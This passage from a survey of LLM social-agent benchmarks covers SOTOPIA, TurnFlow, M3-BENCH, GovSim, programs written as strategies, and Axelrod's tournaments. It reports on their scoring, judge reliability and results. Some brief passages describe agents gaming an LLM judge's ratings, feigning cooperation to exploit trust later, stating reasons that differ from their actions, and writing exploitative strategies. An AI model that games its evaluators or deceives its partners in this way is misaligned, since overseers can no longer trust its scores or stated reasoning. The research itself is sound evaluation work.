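Players take turns to speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. They describe each choice in free text, which the software adds to the history. Unlike Concordia, SOTOPIA has no game master to decide what happens, so if Giselle writes that she puts $400 on the table, that action takes effect. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, which Zhou and colleagues found was normally enough for people to finish.

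In one run with a person playing Giselle, Zane asks for the full $650. Giselle objects that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 and volunteers that this is slightly above his target, which a seller shouldn't reveal. Giselle then offers $400 because she can't tell where the phones came from or whether someone has modified them. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at its exact target of $454, so bargaining could only push the price above it.

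No price meets both targets here, and this is partly an accident of how the researchers generated them. They took the buyer's target from an existing dataset of bargaining tasks, and calculated the seller's from the listed price:

seller's target = listed price / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is a random draw from an exponential distribution with rate 0.5. Zane's target corresponds to an *r* of about 0.07. Any *r* above 0.43 would have put it below Giselle's $454, and under the stated rule this happens with a probability of e^(−0.5 × 0.43), or about 81%. Most draws would therefore have left room for a deal that suited both. A goal score of 5 might be a good result in this sale and a poor one in an easier sale, so it makes sense to compare agents only on the same tasks.

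### Seven scores for one sale

After the episode, a judge rates each character on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and also hired people to rate a sample of episodes with the same instructions. The last two columns of the table show how closely GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Dimension | Range | What it means for Giselle | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing |
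|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Was the price at or near $454? | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | How much did Giselle gain or lose? | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the two part on better or worse terms? | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did Giselle talk naturally and in character? | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did Giselle learn anything new and important? | 0.33 | 0.19 |
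| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did Giselle break a law or a norm? | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did Giselle give away a secret or a hidden intention? | 0.22 | none given |

In the instructions for human raters, reaching an agreement scores 0 or 1 on relationship, because a 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends. Winning a pizza scores 1 on material benefit.

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) explains that the overall score is the average of the seven dimension scores. Every scale spans ten points, so the dimensions nominally have equal weight, but models rarely lost points for secrets or social rules, so these two hardly affect the ranking. GPT-4 averaged −0.14 on secrets and the much weaker MPT-30b averaged −0.07, while their goal scores were 7.62 and 4.10. The average can also hide a serious lapse. For example, in a scenario where one prison inmate has to persuade another to confess,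 the model playing the persuader opened by revealing that she had covered up for her brother.

### How far the judge agrees with people

GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human raters on goals but a poor one on several other dimensions. When it disagreed with people, it tended to give higher scores, especially on secrets and social rules.

The human raters also disagreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues divided each scale into five equal bins and calculated a statistic called free-marginal kappa:

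κ = (*P* − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

Here *P* is the share of paired ratings that fall in the same bin, and 1/5 is the share expected if raters picked bins at random. For goal completion, κ was 0.38, so two raters chose the same bin only about half the time (*P* = 0.51). GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 on this dimension is with the average of several raters' scores, which is steadier than any single rater's scores.

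Agreement between people was high on the secrets dimension (κ = 0.95), but GPT-4 matched their scores worst there. This is probably because most characters leak nothing, so nearly everyone gives a 0. People therefore agree easily, while the correlation between GPT-4's scores and theirs depends on a few unusual episodes.

GPT-4 helped write the characters and scenarios, judged the results, and came out as the best player, but the human ratings don't suggest favouritism. GPT-4 gave its own play an average goal score of 7.62, compared with 7.30 from people. It gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averages of 6.45 and 5.38, while people gave them 5.19 and 4.27. GPT-4's scores were therefore further above the human ones for the other two models than for itself, although the averages come from different samples of episodes.

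GPT-4's scores may become less trustworthy once developers train on them. *SOTOPIA-π* uses GPT-4's ratings as a training signal, and an agent trained this way could learn behavior that GPT-4 rates highly but people wouldn't. The correlations in the table come from models without such training, so they can't rule this out.

### The full set and the hard subset

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. GPT-4 wrote them, often starting from examples in older datasets. The researchers corrected them by hand and discarded 10% of the scenarios. They then drew five suitable pairs of characters for each scenario, which makes 450 tasks.

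For a comparison with people, they picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. They measured difficulty as a gap:

difficulty = (μ_all + 3σ_all) − (μ_GPT-4 − 3σ_GPT-4)

The first bracket estimates the best possible result on the task by adding three standard deviations to the average score of all models. The second estimates GPT-4's worst result by subtracting three standard deviations from its average score. Both estimates stay within the limits of the scale.

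Under this definition, inconsistent performance makes a task count as harder, so a task on which GPT-4 usually does well can rank as harder than one on which it usually does worse. Suppose the best possible result on two tasks is 10. If GPT-4 averages 8 on the first with a standard deviation of 1.5, its estimated worst is 3.5 and the gap is 6.5. If it averages 5 on the second with a standard deviation of 0.3, its estimated worst is 4.1 and the gap is 5.9.

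On the hard tasks, GPT-4 had an average goal score of 4.85 when it played with people. Its human partners scored 5.95, and people playing with each other scored 6.15. People also used far fewer words, about 17 per turn compared with GPT-4's 46. People's advantage on goals is probably real, since human raters found it too, but its size is hard to interpret because the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for GPT-4 and did not also select for difficulty for people.

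Later papers don't always define the hard subset the same way. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes it as 70 tasks, so its scores may not be comparable with the original ones.

### When one model knows both goals

Simulating the phone sale takes less computation if one model is given both goals and writes the whole conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024), which shares two authors with SOTOPIA, tested what difference this makes by running SOTOPIA's 450 tasks in three ways: with separate agents that each knew only their own goal, with separate agents that could also see each other's goals and secrets, and with a single model that wrote both parts.

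GPT-3.5's goal score was 6.95 with private goals, 7.45 when the agents could see everything, and 8.44 when one model wrote both sides of the conversation. For Mixtral, an open model, the scores were 7.49, 8.30 and 8.40. So simulations in which one model knows both sides' goals overstate how well models do when they have to find out what the other person wants.

The script writer also took shortcuts. In bargaining scenarios, 94% of scripted conversations ended in a sale, compared with 30% when the goals were private. With targets like Giselle's and Zane's, walking away is often sensible, so the extra sales are not evidence of better bargaining. In another scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The script writer, who could see both lists of friends, typically brought up the right name 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39%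 for separate agents.

Zhou, Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the scripts, which passed on some of these habits. Its separate agents then reached a deal in 93% of bargaining runs but barely improved at finding the mutual friend, where they had learned to suggest names early without knowing which one was right.

Even with private goals, the agents may have known more about each other than SOTOPIA's rules allow. The paper prints the full prompt for Donovan, one of the strangers at the party. The prompt hides Benjamin's goal but includes his background and his secret, that he comes from a wealthy oil family. A stranger should see neither under the rules, though the printed prompt may be wrong.

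The finding also bears on Smallville, the simulated town with the Valentine's party. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read its code to learn how its characters talked to each other, and found that the first version used something close to a single script writer. This may partly explain why the residents were so obliging.

### The partner is part of the test

The agent that plays Zane is also a language model. Its character and goal stay the same from test to test, but its behavior depends on the model. A different model, or an update to the same one, may hold out for $610 where the old one gave in at $500, so Giselle's score can change even though the agent playing her hasn't.

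Zhou and colleagues saw this effect in their first results, where models did worse overall with weak partners. In one search for a mutual friend, Llama 2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's question. GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed the task.

Researchers have handled the partner's effect on scores in different ways. *Enhancing Social Intelligence* used GPT-4o as a standard partner and ran each task twice to balance the speaking order. It also reports self-play, in which the model plays both characters, but a higher score may then reflect a more agreeable partner as much as a cleverer agent. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains small models with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, reports results separately for each opponent. This makes the dependence on the partner visible but doesn't remove it. Against GPT-5.5, its version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got a goal score of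 7.16 on the full SOTOPIA set, while three other training methods got between 6.12 and 6.87.

### A partner with an agenda

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes more of the conversation partner's behavior. It tests assistants that help a simulated user, so the assistant doesn't play a character. Each of its 490 scenarios lists the facts about the user, the order in which the user reveals them, and what the assistant's final answer must and must not contain. The scenario doesn't fix the user's wording, so the user can react to what the assistant says.

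In one scenario, a beginner wants a simple inventory tracker in Excel. Over the next turns, the user asks to add barcode scanning, links to a payment system, live updates across several locations, automatic supplier orders and demand forecasts. The user then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. To pass, the assistant must recognise that this has become a large software project and reject the timeline.

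Before each user turn, a language model classifies the assistant's last reply, for example by whether it asked a question or ignored a constraint. Fixed rules then decide what the user does next, such as correcting the assistant, supplying a fact or moving on to the next request, and a language model writes the message. For scoring, a model extracts the relevant evidence from the final answer, and ordinary code decides whether the answer passes.

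Chen and colleagues also tested fixing the user's words. They recorded the user's side of a conversation that one model had passed and replayed it to a model that had failed the same scenario with a live user. The second model then passed in 45.8% of cases. When they replayed the user's side of a failed conversation to a model that had passed, that model failed in 54.2% of cases. Replaying the user's side of a model's own earlier conversation changed the result in only 3.6% of cases. The user's recorded words evidently depend on the model the user was originally talking to, so replaying them is not a neutral test of other models.

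The agenda seems to make the choice of simulator model less important. On 100 scenarios, replacing the model that simulates the user changed each tested assistant's pass rate by at most 4 percentage points. Pass rates varied much more across nine assistants, from 42.9% for Qwen3.6-27B to 59.6% for Kimi K3. A 4-point change could still reorder assistants with similar pass rates, since the top two were less than one point apart. A small net change can also mask scenarios that switched from pass to fail and others that switched from fail to pass.

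A designer could write an agenda for Zane too. He might open at $650, drop to $620 once the buyer gives a reason, and explain why he has six phones only if asked. But Zane gets less money when the buyer bargains well, while TurnFlow's users lose nothing when the assistant does well. His agenda would need rules for how far to lower his price and for what kind of argument, so the designer would be deciding in advance which bargaining tactics work.

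### What current scores miss

The judge's goal ratings are now close to the top of the scale. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) tested thirteen models on 240 of its own tasks, whose outcomes it could verify separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 9.75 out of 10 for goal completion, GPT-5.6 Sol 9.63, and even the much older GPT-4o 9.12. The models' rates of verified success differed more. A judge that gives nearly every model a 9 can't distinguish them well, and it may be rewarding conversations that only sound successful.

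The other ratings don't always rise with the goal score. GPT-4o got 2.68 for relationship, while Astra got 2.17 and Sol 1.99. The newer models also lost about as many points for secrets as GPT-4o did. Smaller models still have room to improve on the older tasks. Among the models that *SocialRL* trained, the best average goal score was 8.00 on the full SOTOPIA set and 7.07 on its hard tasks.

Even a verified outcome doesn't show how an agent reached it. An agent may cooperate for several rounds only because it plans to exploit the trust later, and until then its results look the same as an honest partner's. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects three kinds of evidence. Rules score players' actions, such as how often they cooperate or retaliate. A language model scores the reasons players give for each decision, and a separate set of ratings covers their messages. The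 study tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games, ranging from one-off choices to games with hidden roles.

The table shows some averages for the hardest level, where players have private information, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Player | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
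| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Models built for long reasoning, like the two in the middle rows, got excellent marks for their reasons and poor ones for their messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". It suggests a more specific weakness than a low overall score would. These models can apparently analyse a situation well but still fail to say anything useful to the other player.

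The reasoning scores call for some caution. Models don't always describe what drives their decisions, and Xie and colleagues say they measure only the quality of the stated reasons. A mismatch between stated reasons and actions is still informative, for instance when an agent says it will cooperate and then defects. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning and was also one of the contestants, but the researchers report that their main conclusions held when they swapped the judge.

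Xie and colleagues also conclude that people are much more consistent across the three views than models are. The averages above don't show this, since the human scores differ by up to 7.2 points and those of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 2.1. They rely on a separate consistency statistic, which may capture something not visible in the averages, but this claim is weaker than the one about poor communication.

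### What a private conversation keeps and loses

SOTOPIA keeps much of what made Smallville interesting. The characters have different goals and don't know each other's. They can say anything, and sometimes find a solution that wasn't part of either goal. In one scenario, two friends are on a road trip, and one wants to hand over the driving while the other wants to rest. GPT-4 suggested pulling over so that both could sleep.

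SOTOPIA keeps relationships between characters in a simplified form. They determine which scenarios a pair can appear in and what each character knows about the other. GPT-4 also wrote a background story for each relationship, but Zhou and colleagues left these stories out of their experiments, so two old friends know each other's personalities but have no shared past to draw on.

Although the software allows more, the tasks have only two characters, so rumours can't spread and nobody can form an alliance against a third person. Consequences also end with the episode. If Giselle tricks Zane, he may think less of Giselle and the relationship score may fall, but there is no later episode in which he could refuse another sale.

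*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) restores some of this by having characters meet over many episodes, each with a randomly chosen social task. All the models tested got worse at reaching their goals and behaving believably as the episodes went on. A more advanced memory helped, but the best agents still completed significantly fewer goals than people did in scenarios that required understanding what had happened earlier. A single-episode score would not have shown this decline, but the longer test is harder to hold constant because each agent's past behaviour becomes part of the conditions for its next episode.

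The designer's goals stay fixed during an episode. In an open-ended town, Giselle might decide halfway through the conversation that a phone isn't worth the money and ask Zane about graphic design instead. An agent in SOTOPIA can do this too, but the judge still rates its goal completion by the price of the phone.

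## GovSim and strategies written as code: scoring a whole society

Two designs score a whole group directly, which suits questions such as whether five fishers who share a lake will still have fish at the end of the year. The scores in SOTOPIA and Melting Pot don't fit such questions, because SOTOPIA rates each character separately and Melting Pot averages the returns of the focal players. In GovSim, the first design, language-model agents talk to each other and manage a shared resource. In the second, language models write strategies as short computer programs, which then play in groups of up to 256.

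### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which has three settings with the same arithmetic: a lake with fish, a pasture for sheep, and a river that factories pollute.

In the lake version, five agents each decide privately how many tons of fish to catch that month, from 0 to 100. The software removes the fish, sharing them out at random if the agents ask for more than there are. A "mayor" then announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out and the run ends. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. The agents are simplified versions of the ones in Smallville, and their instructions are to maximise their own income over many months.

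The *sustainability threshold* is the most that the group can catch without leaving fewer fish for next month:

*f*(*t*) = max{ *x* : *g*(*h*(*t*) − *x*) ≥ *h*(*t*) }

Here *h*(*t*) is the stock at the start of month *t*, and *g* is the growth factor, which is 2. The threshold is therefore half the current stock. When the lake is full, the group can catch 50 tons, or 10 each.

Suppose each agent catches 10 tons in the first month. The 50 tons left in the lake double to 100, and the agents can do the same every month. If each catches 20 tons, nothing is left and the run ends. Overfishing can also end a run more slowly. If each agent catches 15 tons, 25 are left, and these double to 50. The threshold has now fallen to 25 tons, so the agents will empty the lake if they each catch 10 tons, an amount that would have been safe a month earlier.

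Piatti and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a run, so they report several:

- *Survival time* is the number of months the resource lasts, and *survival rate* is the share of runs that reach month 12.
- *Total gain* is what an agent collects over the run. The nominal maximum is 120 tons each, from catching 10 a month.
- *Efficiency* is the group's catch as a share of 12 × 50 = 600 tons.
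- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 1 means that everyone collected the same amount.
- *Over-usage* is the share of individual catches above the threshold, presumably meaning each agent's fifth of it.

A group can score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. If four agents catch 2 tons each and the fifth catches 42, the group takes exactly 50 tons. The lake lasts all year and efficiency is perfect, but equality is only 0.36.

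### Same arithmetic, different stories

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models that were current in early 2024. In each run, all five agents used the same model. Most groups used up the resource in the first month or two. The best model, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, a survival rate of 53.3%. The table shows how many of the five runs in each setting lasted all 12 months, for the four models with an overall survival rate above 10%.

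| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4-turbo never lost the lake but lost the pasture in the second month of every run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because agents only have to think about fish, not both sheep and grass. That fits three of the four models, but Claude 3 Opus did better with the pasture than with the lake. With only five runs per setting, this could be chance. Either way, keeping the mathematics of a world the same doesn't control everything that affects a language model's behavior, and a survival rate from one story may not carry over to another.

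Survival is also a poor measure of how well a group used the resource. GPT-4o's fishers never let the fish stock collapse, but they caught only 71 tons each, or about 6 a month, when they could have caught 10. GPT-4-turbo's fishers caught 109 tons each.

The researchers also gave the models short written problems about the same situations. When the models had to choose a catch without discussion, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on these problems also survived longer in the simulation. The researchers conclude that most groups failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. This seems plausible for models that emptied the lake in the first month, since even a purely selfish agent would have earned more over the year by leaving some fish.

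### Removing the talk

Piatti and colleagues reran the four models in the table without the group chat. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, and they conclude that communication is critical for cooperation. The results in their appendix support this less strongly. Groups without the chat survived about one month less on average, but neither this difference nor the drop in total gain was statistically significant.

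The effect also varied widely. Claude 3 Opus's shepherds lasted 10.2 months with the chat and 2.3 without it. GPT-4o's fishers lasted all 12 months either way, although over-usage rose from almost nothing to 32% without the chat. This can happen because over-usage counts individual catches. If four agents catch 8 tons each and one catches 18, one catch in five is over the limit, but the lake still recovers. Qwen-110B's fishers lasted longer when they couldn't talk. Discussion clearly helped agents agree on equal shares, but the evidence that it prevented collapse is mixed.

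### "What if everybody does that?"

Moral philosophers use the term *universalization* for asking what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Melting Pot's universalization mode tests this by filling every place with copies of one agent. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. This increased average survival by four months and average gain by 29 units. Claude 3 Haiku's fishers had always emptied the lake in the first month, but with the added sentence they lasted all year in every run.

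The sentence raises a moral question, but it also gives the agents the correct amount, 10 tons each when the lake is full, so they no longer have to calculate it. The improvement might come from thinking about what happens if everyone does the same, or simply from having the number. Asking the question without giving the number could separate the two explanations. The sentence also didn't always work. With it, groups running on Llama 3 70B lasted twelve months instead of one at the lake and the river, but still lost the pasture in the first month.

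### The greedy newcomer

Another test checks whether a group's habits can withstand a newcomer who doesn't share them. Four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to care only about making money and not about whether any fish were left. With four settled agents and one outsider, the setup resembles Melting Pot's resident mode.

The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94 to 72 on a scale of 100. All five lake runs survived, but all ten pasture and river runs failed. The pasture groups lasted 4.4 months on average and the river groups 3.4, so they can't have had long to deal with the newcomer.

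At the lake, the newcomer may even have increased the catch. The average gain was 81 tons with the newcomer, compared with GPT-4o's average of 71 without one. The appendix uses 109 tons as the average without a newcomer, but that figure is GPT-4-turbo's. If GPT-4o played the newcomer runs, as the main text says, the cautious villagers had probably been leaving fish uncaught, and the newcomer took some of them. In one run, the newcomer started with a large catch but cut back after the villagers talked to it.

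The newcomer's behavior is less fixed than a Melting Pot bot's. It runs on the same model as the villagers, with a different goal, so its reform may reflect their persuasiveness or the model's own tendency to go along with a group. Along with adding the newcomer, the test gave the villagers an extra instruction saying that they cared about their village and its people.

### Reruns and changed rules

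*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiments with three runs per condition. As in the original, large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the lake with or without the universalization hint, while smaller models failed without it. A separate replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced the effect of model size.

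Curvo and colleagues then added newer models. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly. When they mixed the two in groups of five, with either four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent or two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, they found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. They also built a reversed setting, in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes the house unliveable.

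Studies from 2026 have mostly changed the rules, so their scores aren't comparable with the 53.3% from 2024, which doesn't measure how today's models perform. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and others in groups of three and five, and limits which agents are connected in some groups of five. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the universalization hint, so agents can coordinate only through their catches. It also sums the gain over all agents, so a total gain of 600 there would correspond to 120 in the original.

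All of GovSim's agents have the same role and the same right to harvest, but other versions change this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) lets groups elect leaders.

GovSim's agents also can't turn an agreement into a binding rule. In one example prompt, an agent named John makes a note to prepare to discuss a lake conservation fund that Jack has proposed. But the fund can exist only in conversation, because the only decision that affects the lake is how much to catch. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. These rules can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. In some versions,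 the lake can't feed all five agents. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. In the original GovSim, researchers couldn't have told whether such a group collapsed because it failed to think of a solution or because it rejected one.

### Asking for a strategy instead of a move

A GovSim run needs many calls to a language model. Piatti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of 12 simulated months cost about $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4, and rate limits made some runs take a day. This makes it hard to study societies of hundreds of agents.

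Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoid most of these calls. Joel Leibo, one of the four authors, also worked on Melting Pot. The researchers give a model the rules of a game and ask it to design a strategy with a particular *attitude*, such as "collective" or "exploitative". The model describes the strategy in words, and a language model then turns the description into a program. The program receives the history of the game and returns either cooperate or defect. For each game, the researchers collected 512 programs per model and attitude. They replaced programs that failed their safety tests but kept those with faulty logic, because those mistakes are part of the model's performance.

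Willis and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. First, language models can be bad at choosing moves one at a time, and sometimes don't notice that an opponent is copying them. Second, the researchers expect people to give AI assistants a general direction, represented here by the attitude, and then let them act without checking each decision.

Once the programs exist, running them again takes very little compute. Generating them took one or two days, and each analysis then took a few hours on one server. The programs also run without the original model, so an update by its developer can't change the result.

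Programs can also be inspected before anyone uses them. In the public goods game, each cooperating player contributes one coin. The software doubles the total and divides it equally among all players, including those who kept their coin. A typical "selfish" program by GPT-5.4 Mini defects in the first round. If fewer than half of the others cooperate two rounds in a row, it defects for the rest of the game, so a group made up of copies of this program will never cooperate. Among players who always cooperate, the same program defects twice, then cooperates until the last round, when it defects again. A reader can work all this out from the code, but can learn how a GovSim agent responds to a situation only by putting it in that situation.

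### Societies of up to 256 programs

Willis and colleagues used three games, each normally lasting 20 rounds. One is the public goods game. Another is a collective risk game, in which everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The third is similar to GovSim's lake. If everyone cooperates, the group takes half the stock and it grows back completely, but if everyone defects in the same round, nothing is left.

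With four players, the stock starts at 16, and each player takes 2 by cooperating or 4 by defecting. If all four cooperate for 20 rounds, each earns 40. If all four defect in the first round, each earns 4 and the game is effectively over. If only one defects in the first round, that player earns 4, the others earn 2 each, and the stock recovers only to 13.5.

Each society is defined by a model, a group size of 4, 16, 64 or 256, and the number of members with each attitude. Programs drawn at random to match that mix play the game, and the group's score is its total reward divided by the number of players and rounds. Repeating this 200 times for every possible mix produces a curve that shows how the score changes as the number of exploitative members rises.

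In the resource game, every model did worse in larger groups. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's programs achieved the best possible result at every group size, and only when every program in the group was collective. In the public goods game, groups of Claude's exploitative programs got the worst possible result, while groups of DeepSeek R1's exploitative programs still did well.

### Are newer models worse for society?

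The February version of the study concludes that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. In the resource game, groups of programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most programs in the group were meant to put collective gain first. Groups of programs written by two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, did better.

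But the older models' programs differed little between the two attitudes. Willis and colleagues measured this by feeding each program every possible history of a short game and recording how often it cooperated. They then divided the gap between a model's average collective and average exploitative program by the spread within each set. For the resource game, the result was 0.6 for Claude, 0.2 for Llama and 0.1 for Mistral. Mistral's "exploitative" programs were therefore nearly the same as its collective ones, and societies of these programs fared better largely because the model hadn't followed the instruction to write exploitative strategies.

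The sample is also small, and the models differ in much more than age. Llama and Mistral failed to turn some of their descriptions into working programs, which probably left them with simpler strategies. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model like the three newer ones, was the most robust in the public goods game. A revised version of the study tests only three recent models, so it can't be used to compare generations. The results support the narrower claim that models better at following instructions are also better at exploiting others when a user asks them to.

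### Letting users switch

Willis and colleagues also modelled what happens if people can switch to whatever works best for others. They start with 512 simulated users, spread evenly over the models and attitudes. Each user's program plays four games in random groups of 4 or 64. In the February version, the 64 most successful users then keep their programs. The others each copy another user's model and attitude, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and 10% of these copies change at random. The process stops when 75% of users have the same model and attitude, or after 200 generations.

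Exploitative programs won in most conditions. In groups of 64, exploitative Claude programs won all 100 simulations of the public goods game and the collective risk game, and 98 of the resource game. The exception was the resource game in groups of four, where collective programs always won. In groups of four, no combination ever reached 75%, so the winner was only the most common combination after 200 generations.

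Small groups help cooperators for two reasons. A player who contributes a coin to the public good gets back half a coin in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also more likely to land in a group with only other cooperators. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective programs, while a group of 64 practically never does. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) also finds that a population's behavior changes with the number of agents, but not in proportion to it. A result from GovSim's five fishers may therefore not apply to a large fleet of agents.

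The revised version uses newer models and a different copying rule, in which users compare earnings and the designer sets how strongly a difference makes them switch. Selfish programs still dominated in groups of 64, but GPT-5.4 Mini's programs were now the most common in the public goods and collective risk games. The general pattern seems more robust than which model wins.

The attitude also predicted the outcome poorly. In the resource game with strong selection and groups of four, 87% of users ended up with selfish programs by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and only 12% with collective programs of any kind. Yet the groups achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the worst outcome. Gemini's selfish programs often begin by cooperating, which is enough to keep a small group's stock from collapsing.

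### Who emptied the lake?

A group score doesn't identify the agent that caused a collapse. Suppose five fishers start with a full lake and catch 70 tons in a month. The stock falls to 60 tons after regrowth whether each caught 14, or four caught 10 and one caught 30. GovSim's equality measure is 1 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, but it doesn't identify which agent caught 30 tons.

GovSim records every catch, so a researcher can look up who took the most, but that may not settle who was responsible for the lake's collapse. In the earlier example, each of the five agents catches 15 tons in the first month and then 10 tons from a stock of 50 in the second. Any one of them could have prevented the collapse by catching 6 tons less in the second month, and all five behaved the same way. An agent might also catch very little but persuade the others that the lake can stand more fishing,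 in which case a researcher relying on the catch records would blame the wrong agents.

When strategies are programs, one can at least replace a single player and run the game again. But how much that player's program matters to the group depends on who else is playing. In the collective risk game with four players, everyone gets 2 coins if at least two contribute. If exactly two contribute and one of them stops, the group loses 8 coins and the one who stopped saves 1. If three contribute and one stops, nobody loses anything.

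This limitation matters more in mixed groups like those of Curvo and colleagues, where a weak model can score well because of its partners. When every agent runs on the same model, the group score describes how that model behaves among copies of itself.

The two designs also keep different things fixed. GovSim fixes the resource and leaves the agents free to negotiate, make promises and restrain a greedy newcomer. The agents are only as stable as the model behind them, and Piatti and colleagues couldn't make the outputs fully repeatable even at the setting that minimises randomness. Willis and colleagues also fix the agents, as programs that can respond to others only in ways the model wrote beforehand. The strategy a model writes may differ from what it would do round by round.

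The lack of conversation visibly hurt results in the collective risk game. Some programs written by GPT-5 Mini followed a rota in which, for example, even-numbered players contribute in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because the other players wouldn't know about them. When the others didn't keep to the rota, these programs punished them by defecting, and GPT's groups of 16 or more did extremely badly. In GovSim, an agent could have proposed the rota in the group chat.

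## Axelrod's tournaments and CoopEval: entrants as each other's co-players

A designer can avoid building co-players by letting the entrants play one another. The last phase of the Concordia Contest did this, and the leader of the first phase lost the lead. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, had used the same approach in two computer tournaments around 1980. His analysis of the second shows how well a few opponents can stand in for a large field.

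### Two tournaments, one winner

Both tournaments used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. The entries were programs, like the strategies Willis and colleagues collected from language models, but written by people.

Axelrod (1980) recruited mainly game theory experts for the first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of the 14 entries played 200-move games against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. An entry's score was its average over all these opponents. Anatol Rapoport won with *tit for tat*, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats the other player's previous move.

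*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the second tournament, which had 62 entries and again included the random program. The entrants had seen the results of the first tournament and could plan around them. They no longer knew when a game would end, so they couldn't plan to defect on the last move. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, and it won again.

Tit for tat won on average score, but it would have had no wins if Axelrod had counted head-to-head results. It defects only after the other player has defected, so the best it can do in a game is tie. It lost one game by 236 points to 241 against a program that made occasional unprovoked defections.

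### Five opponents instead of sixty-three

With 63 programs in the second tournament, the full table of results had 63 × 63 entries. Axelrod looked for a few opponents whose results would be enough to predict an entry's overall score, and found five. His formula was

*T* = 120 + 0.202*S*₆ + 0.198*S*₃₀ + 0.110*S*₃₅ + 0.072*S*₄₆ + 0.086*S*₂₇

Here *T* is the predicted tournament score, and *S*₆ is the entry's average score against the program that finished sixth, with the other subscripts likewise giving finishing places. The predictions correlated at 0.979 with the actual scores, so they explained 96% of the variance (0.979² ≈ 0.96).

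Axelrod called the five programs representatives. Three of them never defected first. The other two tested how opponents responded to unprovoked defections. Tester, which finished 46th, defected on the first move and switched to cooperating if the other player retaliated. If not, it soon began to defect on every other move. Tranquilizer, which finished 27th, usually cooperated for a dozen or two dozen moves before defecting.

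Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament from its surviving code. The formula they fitted with the same five representatives explained 95.7% of the variance. They compare this with an original value of 97.9%, but 0.979 was Axelrod's correlation, which corresponds to about 95.8% of the variance, so the new fit was practically as good as the original.

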